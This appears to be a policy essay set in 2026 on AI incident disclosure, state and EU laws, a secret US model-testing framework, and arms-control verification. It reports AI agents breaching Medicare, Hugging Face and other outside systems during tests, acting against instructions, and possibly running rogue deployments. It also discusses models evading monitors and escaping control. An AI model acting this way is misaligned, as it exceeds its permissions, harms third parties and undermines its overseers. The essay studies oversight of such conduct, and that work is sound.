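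Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the break-in to the email. (The break-in was on 19 June in Australia, so the true interval was about a day shorter.) For roughly the first 55 days, OpenAI had apparently not noticed the break-in. For the other 29, it had a record of the incident but had not told the agency. A rule requiring prompt notice could have shortened only those 29 days. Shortening the first 55 would have required better monitoring, and OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff to such activity.

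OpenAI said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Checking takes time, and the email still contained an apparent mistake. It said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI could still have sent an early warning while it checked the details. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

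The Australian government was also slow to inform the public. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without "mutual agreement". By then the site had been offline for three days, so the government had less reason to wait until the weakness was fixed.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, became public much faster. OpenAI's technical report dates it to 11–13 July, during a test of its agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before anyone had established who was responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably done it, and said so publicly the next day.

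Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI had noticed that models under test were reaching the internet. The company later acknowledged that such signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Other developers who ran similar tests could have used the warning, but outsiders heard nothing about it at the time.

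The table adds other incidents from 2026 and one from autumn 2025. The dates for the Anthropic case come from Anadolu Agency's July 2026 report. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* gives the dates of the two cases in which OpenAI's models uploaded files, and The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes the German wiki case.

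| Incident | Date of event | Developer knew | Outsiders told | Who told them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | Unclear | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents put working files on the public internet | April 2026 | Unclear | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
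| OpenAI agents take over a dormant German wiki | Spring | Before the press report | Early September | Reuters |
| OpenAI model posts test results online against instructions | About 11 May or earlier | Unclear | 20 July | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare site | 18 June | By 12 August | Government: 10 September; public: late September | OpenAI; then Albanese |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Attack: 16 July; OpenAI's role: 21 July | Hugging Face; then OpenAI |

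Google's Gemini also gained access to several outside systems without permission, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The article gives no dates and describes Gemini as a consumer model, so the case does not show how long a company can hide an internal model.

Most of the disclosure lags were months long. The exception is the Hugging Face case, where the victim noticed the attack and announced it. Many victims will not notice, as with Services Australia, which apparently did not know an agent had entered its site until OpenAI emailed it.

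The table cannot include incidents that are still secret, so the lags look shorter than they are. Suppose ten incidents happen in June and outsiders learn of one each month, starting in July. By September they know of three, with an average lag of two months. Once they know of all ten, the average will be five and a half months.

The table also cannot show which company is the most careless. OpenAI appears often partly because it searched its old records after July and published some of what it found. A company that never looked would have a clean record. OpenAI also knew about the German wiki and decided not to report it, on the grounds that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already described. Outsiders could not judge that reasoning until Reuters reported the case.

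### OpenAI's reporting deadlines

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out rules for deciding when to disclose cases of misalignment. Any employee can now flag a case for review. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, but has set no fixed limit for complex ones.

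Incidents that affect someone outside the company go on the slow track, where OpenAI promises only an initial notice as soon as possible, so the incidents that matter most to outsiders have no firm deadline. Some delay in telling the public is justified, because publicity could lead criminals to a weakness before the victim has repaired it, but this is not a reason to delay telling the victim. The framework's first six reports did not mention the Medicare case, which OpenAI had known about for at least five weeks.

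OpenAI adopted these deadlines voluntarily. Transformer reports that even the Hugging Face attack might not have counted as a reportable incident under state AI laws.

### What companies could disclose, and what it would cost them

Incident reports reach outsiders after something has gone wrong. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies regularly disclose how they use models internally, and they consider what each kind of information would cost the company:

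| | What the company would disclose | Cost to the company | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | How internal models relate to public ones and where they are far ahead; scores on tests of AI research skills; share of computing power for running models that goes to internal ones | Reveals strategy, including models still in training; may push rivals to speed up; tests are expensive | Tell auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay; summarise sensitive figures; test at major updates or every 90 days |
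| **Usage** | Tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; how much of their work on training systems an expert reviews | Reveals working methods and new uses; may attract criticism | Publish a broad summary and give trusted outsiders the details |
| **Safety mitigations** | Monitoring and other safeguards; how the company tested them; scores on tests for misalignment | May help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade the safeguards; may reveal that they are weak | Publish general methods and send sensitive details through secure channels |
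| **Governance** | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report problems and respond to bad behaviour; how often the rules change | May embarrass the company or discourage it from examining itself closely | Publish a summary and let outsiders review the rest in confidence |

Among safety mitigations, Charnock and colleagues distinguish training that shapes a model's behavior from safeguards that catch misbehavior. Describing the training usually reveals no particular weakness, but a detailed description of a monitoring system could help someone defeat it. Outside experts can still help improve such a system in private. David Rein of METR, for example, spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

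The remedies address companies' concerns about trade secrets better than their fear of embarrassment. A summary can leave out a method and still be useful to the public, but one that leaves out poor safety practice defeats the purpose. Charnock and colleagues concede that regulators may dislike what they read, and argue that companies benefit from finding problems early. That is true of a company that wants to fix the problems, but one that fears what it would find may prefer not to look, just as a seller may choose not to test a product if it would have to publish the result. A company could also point to a rival's weaker rules to excuse its own.

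Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies unwilling to disclose everything start with four items: the worrying behaviour they watch for and how they plan to respond, the ways in which their internal models surpass public ones, the safeguards on internal models, and the share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews. They chose these because they expect each to be useful and fairly easy to report. The gap between internal and public models is most relevant to Kokotajlo's worry, since outsiders would learn that a new capability exists without learning how to build it.

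Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce but slow for this industry. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026, so quarterly reports could miss a generation of models until the next one was nearly ready. Timely disclosure would therefore depend mostly on the duty to report significant changes, which relies on the company to decide what is significant.

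The largest weakness is that outsiders may be unable to check the reports. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement stays on the record and could be used against them later. This would deter a company that expected the truth to come out. The truth about the German wiki came out only because journalists found it. They would have nothing to find if a model misbehaved entirely within a company's own computers.

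### What METR saw and what it could publish

Outside evaluators can check some of these claims. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw *chains of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which of their unpublished evidence could appear in the public report.

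The companies held back little that mattered in that case. METR stated that they had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main, unflattering conclusion that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. Because METR examined four companies at once, none of them looked uniquely bad for having taken part.

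In May 2026, METR publicly criticised the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly designed questions. Anthropic had not published much of the other evidence, including internal tests and signs of acceleration that it monitored. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

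METR had deeper access for its November report on Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, its researchers interviewed staff and examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. In Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

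Anthropic used its right to remove unpublished information, and this time it removed a great deal. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the cuts included most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining what was driving the acceleration could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

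He gives a good reason for withholding research methods, and the public still learned the most important result. But outsiders cannot tell whether everything Anthropic removed would have helped a competitor. METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret some of the evidence, and other experts could have helped if Anthropic had published more of it.

People outside the company could not easily have reached the same result. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR raised the estimate by including models the public had not seen, and gave readers a reason beyond the company's word to believe the figure.

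Such verdicts help only if rivals and governments trust the evaluator. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it depends on the companies for access and uses their models for free. The companies take part voluntarily, so one that dislikes a report can refuse to cooperate with the next.

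## AI disclosure laws and the unpublished US testing framework

METR can look inside AI companies only with their permission. A law can make a company disclose what it would rather hide, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted disclosure laws for the most capable AI models. The US federal government has no such law, but it tests some models itself under rules it has declined to publish.

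### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers *frontier models*, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, though smaller ones must also report serious incidents.

Each large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what precautions it takes, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. The framework must also cover the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. To count, the incident must also involve a model helping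 someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaping control.

Under SB 53, companies write their own frameworks, so a careless company can set itself easy rules. But breaking those rules is illegal, and a company that materially changes them must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute's evaluators found that several companies have weakened earlier safety commitments. SB 53 still allows this, but the publication requirement makes it harder to hide.

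When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. It does not have to publish this for a model it uses only internally, because the law does not count a company's own use as deployment. Instead, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

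These summaries are confidential, and Californians cannot get them through the state's public records law. In Pozen's terms, the dangers of internal models are now a shallow secret in California, because everyone can know that companies file the summaries but not what is in them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. Legislators reasoned that releasing the summaries might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold the description of a weak safeguard, but a poorer reason to withhold the fact that an internal model has passed one of the danger thresholds in the company's own published framework.

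A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. CalMatters (2025) reported shortly before the law took effect that only three of the 13 companies in a recent Stanford study regularly reported incidents.

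### Who checks the reports

SB 53 does not require anyone to inspect the companies. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law dropped them. Enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the state attorney general's own suspicions, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules.

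The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, a limit that legislators cut from $10 million. The maximum penalty is only 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company classed as "large". If the attorney general had a one in five chance of learning about a hidden incident, the expected penalty would be at most $200,000. A large company might well pay more than that to avoid a week of bad publicity. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk may deter companies more, because a lie in a published document can also interest investors and federal regulators.

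*Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examined how to put the law into practice. Under the intended bargain, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then verify their claims. In November 2026, more than a year after the governor signed the law, Singer and colleagues still thought California needed to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents. They also listed basic choices that would shape the law for years, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

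The public has had little evidence for judging the law's first year. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing its yearly incident reports until January 2027. The reports will combine cases and leave out names, so readers will be able to see whether incidents are becoming more common but not which company is careless.

California may also struggle to find people who can verify the companies' claims. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI.

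### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses most of California's definitions but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes the same general approach and adds independent audits, which California dropped.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. A voluntary Code of Practice details the Act's requirements and gives companies that sign it a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Before releasing a model in Europe, signatories give the Commission's AI Office a report on its risks. They must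 also have independent experts evaluate the model, unless one of the code's exceptions applies.

The laws differ most in how they handle incidents:

| | What a company must report | Who receives the report | Deadline | Who can check | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Deaths or injuries after theft of a model's weights or loss of control; catastrophes; some deception of the developer by a model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | No routine inspection; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
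| **New York** | Much the same as California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The state, after a report or complaint | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **European Union** | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The Commission can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

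Only the European fine increases with a company's turnover. It could reach €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. Under every law in the table, the report goes to a government office, and the developer is not required to publish it.

### A break-in that hurts nobody

Suppose a company is testing an unreleased model. The model escapes its test environment, enters another company's system, copies some files and leaves. Nobody is hurt. Several of the 2026 incidents were roughly like this.

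In California, a developer would probably not have to report a model that left through a network connection someone forgot to close and copied another company's files. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must make a catastrophe materially more likely, and it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. This model would not qualify because it did not deceive anyone. If it had hidden its activity from the developer's monitors, the developer might have to tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but it would not have to tell the company whose files the model copied.

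The office might also learn of the break-in if the developer took it seriously enough to mention it in its next summary of internal risks, but the law requires summaries of assessments, not a list of things that went wrong. The company could also promise in its own framework to report such events. Failing to report one would then break the law, which gives a cautious company a small reason to promise less.

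The result would be much the same under New York's law, with a shorter deadline if the law covered the incident at all. In Illinois, an auditor reading the company's records might find the break-in months later, too late for the victim to respond quickly.

In the EU, whether a company must report an incident during testing depends partly on its plans for the model. The AI Act applies to models that a company puts on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before that. But signatories to the Code of Practice agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, so a company that intends to sell the model in Europe may have to report what happens during testing. A model that nobody means to sell, like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare site, probably falls outside the Act. If the model is covered and the breach is serious, the AI Office is the most likely of the four authorities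 to hear of the break-in, because the code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

A Reuters explainer published by CNA in September 2026 found that American companies had no broad duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model that had not yet caused concrete harm. Every state has a law on leaks of personal data, and companies with publicly traded shares must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. These rules help if the model copied customers' details or did serious financial damage, but they mostly rely on the attacked company to notice the break-in and report it.

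In the simplest version of the case, the company would not have to tell any American authority or the victim. The legislators defined incidents mainly by the harm they cause. That makes sense for a law about catastrophes, but a harmless break-in also shows that the company's controls have failed, and people can learn from it before a harmful one occurs. A better rule would require the company to report any unauthorised entry into an outsider's system and to tell the owner. The report would describe the company's conduct and need not reveal how it built the model.

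Such a trigger would catch some trivial cases. During tests between May and August 2026, for instance, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Officials could handle such events with a short form. A duty to report every strange action by a model would be much worse, since a company may run billions of tests and a small staff could not read the results.

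### Protection for employees

Employees are often the first to know about a failure that a company has not reported. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send each person who uses it a monthly update.

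The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers the break-in from a log may have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts and is little help if hiding the break-in was legal. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, although AI companies use contractors for some of their testing.

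SB 53 protects employees who take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, but not those who tell a journalist or the victim. This restriction keeps sensitive details away from competitors and attackers, and it works if the officials who receive the report act on it. It would work badly in the situation Kokotajlo fears, where the White House already knows about a secret project and wants it to stay secret. The EU's general whistleblower law is broader. It covers contractors and protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act.

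### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary scheme for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Trump had called off the signing of an earlier order because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

Under the scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs much of America's electronic spying and code-breaking, decides in consultation with other officials, using classified tests and a classified threshold. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose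 these partners together. The partners might include power grid operators or banks, which could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers get a similar tool.

This is useful, but it leaves out much of what outsiders might worry about. The order covers cyberattacks but not biological weapons or loss of control. It also ties access to a planned release, so a company that meant to keep a model to itself would have no set time to offer it for testing.

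The order rules out any mandatory licence for new models, but it is harder to tell whether the scheme is voluntary in practice. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use its early access to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers. In August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) went further and claimed that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI was arguing for a law to replace this practice, so its description is not neutral, but the government could hardly refute the claim without publishing the criteria.

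### The decision not to publish

Officials finished the framework by the beginning of August. Semafor reported that the White House confirmed it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to release the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

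*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the framework. The legal group Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for them. The government promptly sent 132 pages, and the AI critic Marcus (2026) examined them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance, but the pages showed that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

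Because the pages are blank, the public cannot tell whether the framework is weak. Protect Democracy continued its lawsuit and expected to agree on a timetable for further releases.

### The argument over secrecy

Developers who were not part of the discussions about the federal framework cannot tell in advance whether it will cover a model. By contrast, when California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53, it must consider whether a developer can work out before training that the law applies, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A developer can ask the government about the federal rules, but OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the discussions and probably know better what to ask. Large firms also gain if they can tell customers that the government has reviewed their models, since customers cannot check what the review found.

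Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, argues that criteria known only to a few powerful officials and companies invite corruption and avoidable mistakes. An administration could delay a model from a company it disliked, and outsiders could not compare the decision with earlier ones. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the rules would keep any such evidence secret.

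The complaint about large firms has limits. Semafor cites a Politico report that the government would examine only the most capable American models and exempt cheaper ones. If so, most small companies need not worry about the threshold. But the exemption could leave dangerous models unexamined, because cheaper models improve, and today's second-best model may be as dangerous as last year's best.

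The first argument for secrecy is that the tests cover sensitive subjects. A test of hacking ability may include unpatched software flaws, and detailed results would reveal to foreign spies what American models can do. Developers who knew the questions could also train their models to pass or fail. Some of the scheme's value to the government is a head start on new methods of attack and defence, which it would lose by announcing them.

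Semafor also argues that there is not much to hide yet. It compares AI to aviation in the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of accidents, research and regulation. The private sector knows more than the government about AI safety, and few people expect any test to certify a model as safe. On this view, officials are still working out what to measure, and critics are wrong to imagine a hidden standard as firm as those for drugs or cars.

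That is a reason for the government not to promise too much. It is a weaker reason for secrecy, since researchers outside government could help improve an immature test if they knew how it worked. METR found flaws in Anthropic's staff survey because the company had described it in a published report. If officials fear that publishing a crude test would embarrass them or give people false confidence in the models that passed, they can publish the test's limits along with its results. A secret test can also give false confidence once a company mentions that it took part.

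### Publishing the outcome without the questions

The government could publish the threshold and the outcomes while keeping the contents of the tests secret, just as school exam candidates know the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions. This would meet most of the critics' demands and most of the defenders' needs.

A published threshold might state that a model is covered if it can break into a well-defended network without human help. This would probably reveal little, because most foreign governments could guess that the NSA cares about this ability. Publishing an exact pass mark would be riskier, because a developer could try to keep its model just below it. But if the mark were 60 out of 100 tasks, a developer would find it difficult to aim for 59 without knowing the tasks, and testers could replace them regularly. Testers could also release old tasks once software companies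 had fixed the flaws involved, so that outside researchers could judge the quality of past tests.

For each model, the government could then announce who submitted it and when, whether it was covered, and whether officials asked for a delay or changes. At present, a company's silence might mean that it never took part, that its model fell below the threshold, or that officials found something alarming. Publishing the submission details and whether the model was covered would distinguish these cases. It would also let Congress and the press see whether the government treated similar companies alike.

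Announcing that a model is dangerous could alert thieves that its weights are worth stealing, which is the kind of attention Bostrom warns about. This risk is greatest before release, so officials could delay the announcement until the model is released. It would then reveal little new, because SB 53 already requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk of cyberattacks. The government could wait longer if a vulnerability remained unrepaired, and the order already provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs. A fixed limit on the delay would stop this exception from becoming permanent.

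The public would still have to trust the evaluators. The NSA defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it may see a model's hacking skill as an asset. The NIH had a similar conflict of interest when it funded the bird flu experiments and defended them in public. A second evaluator with access to the same secret tests could help. In its August blueprint, ARI proposes that the government and accredited private firms both examine models once enough competent firms exist, and that any marked difference between their findings lead to a review.

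The same blueprint would similarly make safety standards and company frameworks public, while companies would confidentially give the government details of how they do their research. They would publish summaries only on safety, evaluation and human oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive than the rest and more useful to the public.

### Proposals for a federal law

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to keep the government informed about their frontier models, plan for the most severe dangers and let auditors check that they followed the plans, Gizmodo reported. The draft would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal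 AI Regulatory Standard*.

Parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would presumably be suspended. This might still be an improvement if the federal audits were thorough, because California has none. If they were not, the country would lose the state reports and get little in return. ARI suggests a safer rule, under which obeying a federal requirement would satisfy a state one only if the federal one covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. SB 53 has a similar provision for incident reports, which lets California accept reports made under federal rules if those rules are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter.

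Four senators, two from each party, announced a disclosure bill on 24 September. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, would enforce it. The commission can already act against companies that mislead customers about safety, and a disclosure duty would let it also act against companies that say nothing. Another bill before Congress would make companies report dangerous behaviour by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight. This bill comes closest to covering a break-in that hurts nobody, at least where the model was trying to escape control.

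The proposals on AI research go further into the companies' own work. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 26 October 2026) described an ARI plan to give the government a closer view of how AI is used to build new models. ARI's August blueprint had outlined how such a system could work. It would cover developers that had started to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI based the idea on the reports that publicly traded companies file for investors.

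The reports would rely on figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power used by AI systems working on their own and the share of those systems' output that a person examines. Suppose that such systems used half of a company's research computing in one quarter and 80% in the next, while the share of their output that people checked fell from 20% to 5%. A regulator would see that human oversight was shrinking, even if the company had released no new model. Companies could add estimates of how much faster AI made their staff, but only as a supplement. This limit is sensible, given how little weight METR put on similar estimates from Anthropic's employees.

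Computing power is an imperfect measure, because a company could run many agents that achieved little, or a few that transformed its research. The company would also decide whether a change was material enough to report early. But it would face penalties for knowingly false statements and missing records, and the government could inspect the records behind a filing. The government would have stronger powers than METR, since a company that disliked its conclusions could not end the arrangement. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, also wants Congress to legislate on this subject. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models.

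The administration may act before Congress does. On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory incident reports and that companies were responsible for what their agents did, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make its recommendations. Until a new rule takes effect, the federal government will depend on voluntary promises, including those leading developers made at the White House in September, and on companies deciding for themselves which incidents to report.

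## Verifying a US-China agreement on AI

Disclosure laws in California and the European Union do not bind a laboratory in China. Limiting AI in both the United States and China would require an agreement between two governments that compete with and spy on each other, and either might be running a project the other does not know about.

Rivals rarely limit their weapons, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. A government can prove it is complying by letting the other side inspect, but governments seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the *transparency-security trade-off*, the problem that access that proves compliance also reveals what an adversary could exploit.

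### When spying is enough

The model has two countries. One, the builder, could develop a new weapon. The other, the monitor, can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces. In every period the two divide something they both want, such as territory or influence. The new weapon would let the builder demand a larger share, so without a deal it tries to develop the weapon, and the monitor may respond in ways that greatly harm both countries.

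A deal avoids these costs. The monitor offers the builder a better share than it would otherwise get, and in return the builder does not arm. If the monitor catches the builder cheating, the deal ends.

Suppose first that there are no inspectors and the monitor relies on its own spies and satellites. The builder can be trusted to comply only if it expects to lose at least as much from cheating as it would gain:

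δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The symbols mean:

- δ is the discount factor, which is how much a benefit in the next period is worth compared with the same benefit now.
- λ is the probability that one period of secret work produces the weapon.
- τ is the probability that the monitor detects a period of secret work that has not produced the weapon.
- S is the surplus, the total value that the two sides save by having a deal. It is also the largest reward the monitor could offer, since it would be better off without the deal if it gave more.
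- k is the cost of one period of secret work.
- G is how much better off the builder would be with the weapon than it would be after the deal collapsed.

The left side is the builder's expected loss. If the weapon works, the builder will reveal it to demand more, and so lose its reward. If the work fails, the builder loses its reward only if the monitor notices. The right side is the expected gain from the weapon minus the cost of the work.

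With a discount factor of 0.95, a success rate of 0.1 per period, a cost of 0.1, a surplus of 2 and a gain of 8, the right side is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 8, or 0.66. The left side is 1.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.19 + 1.71τ, so the deal works if τ is at least about 0.27.

Detection can therefore deter cheating even when it is far from certain. At that rate, a builder that kept working until it succeeded or was caught would succeed about 29% of the time, yet would do no better by cheating than by complying. But the required detection rate, τ, rises quickly if cheating becomes easier or more rewarding. It would have to be about 0.68 if the chance of success per period were 0.2 instead of 0.1, and about 0.50 if the gain were 12 instead of 8.

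Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their large warships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The same governments failed to limit aircraft because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers.

### How inspections can destroy a deal

If spying is not enough, the builder can let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the builder was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. In practice, inspectors also learn where the builder's forces are, how good they are and how to attack them.

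The same numbers illustrate the danger. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two sides have 20 to divide over the long run. If the monitor would get 12 and the builder 6 without a deal, a deal creates a surplus of 2. The weapon would be worth 14 to the builder, 8 more than it would get without a deal.

Each side now has an alternative to the deal. The builder can expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 6.36 to it. The monitor can collect this period's benefits, worth up to 1, and attack in the next period using what its inspectors have learned. A deal has to give each side at least as much as its alternative, so it is possible only if the two alternatives together are worth no more than 20. For that to hold, an attack on the inspected builder must be worth no more than about 13.3 to the monitor.

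Three levels of access might then look like this:

| Access | Chance of detecting cheating per period | Value of an attack to the monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspectors | 0.1 | 12 | No deal, because the builder would cheat |
| Some sites | 0.4 | 13 | A deal is possible |
| Every site | 0.9 | 14 | No deal, because the monitor would attack |

If even a little access made attacking much more attractive, no level of inspection would work. Britain blocked inspections of land and air forces in the early 1930s for a similar reason. It did not want other countries to see how little war material it had, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

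Careful design can sometimes save a deal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet or American missile site at any time, but later realised that it could not accept its own proposal. For the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength.

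The model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because a builder that complied might still be punished.

### Iraq before 1991 and before 2003

Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon before the 1991 Gulf War. International inspectors had been checking the nuclear material Iraq declared, but Iraq did not declare its weapons work. American intelligence agencies also missed how large and advanced the programme was. After the war, Iraq kept hiding parts of it, along with most of its biological weapons programme. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States discovered these only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

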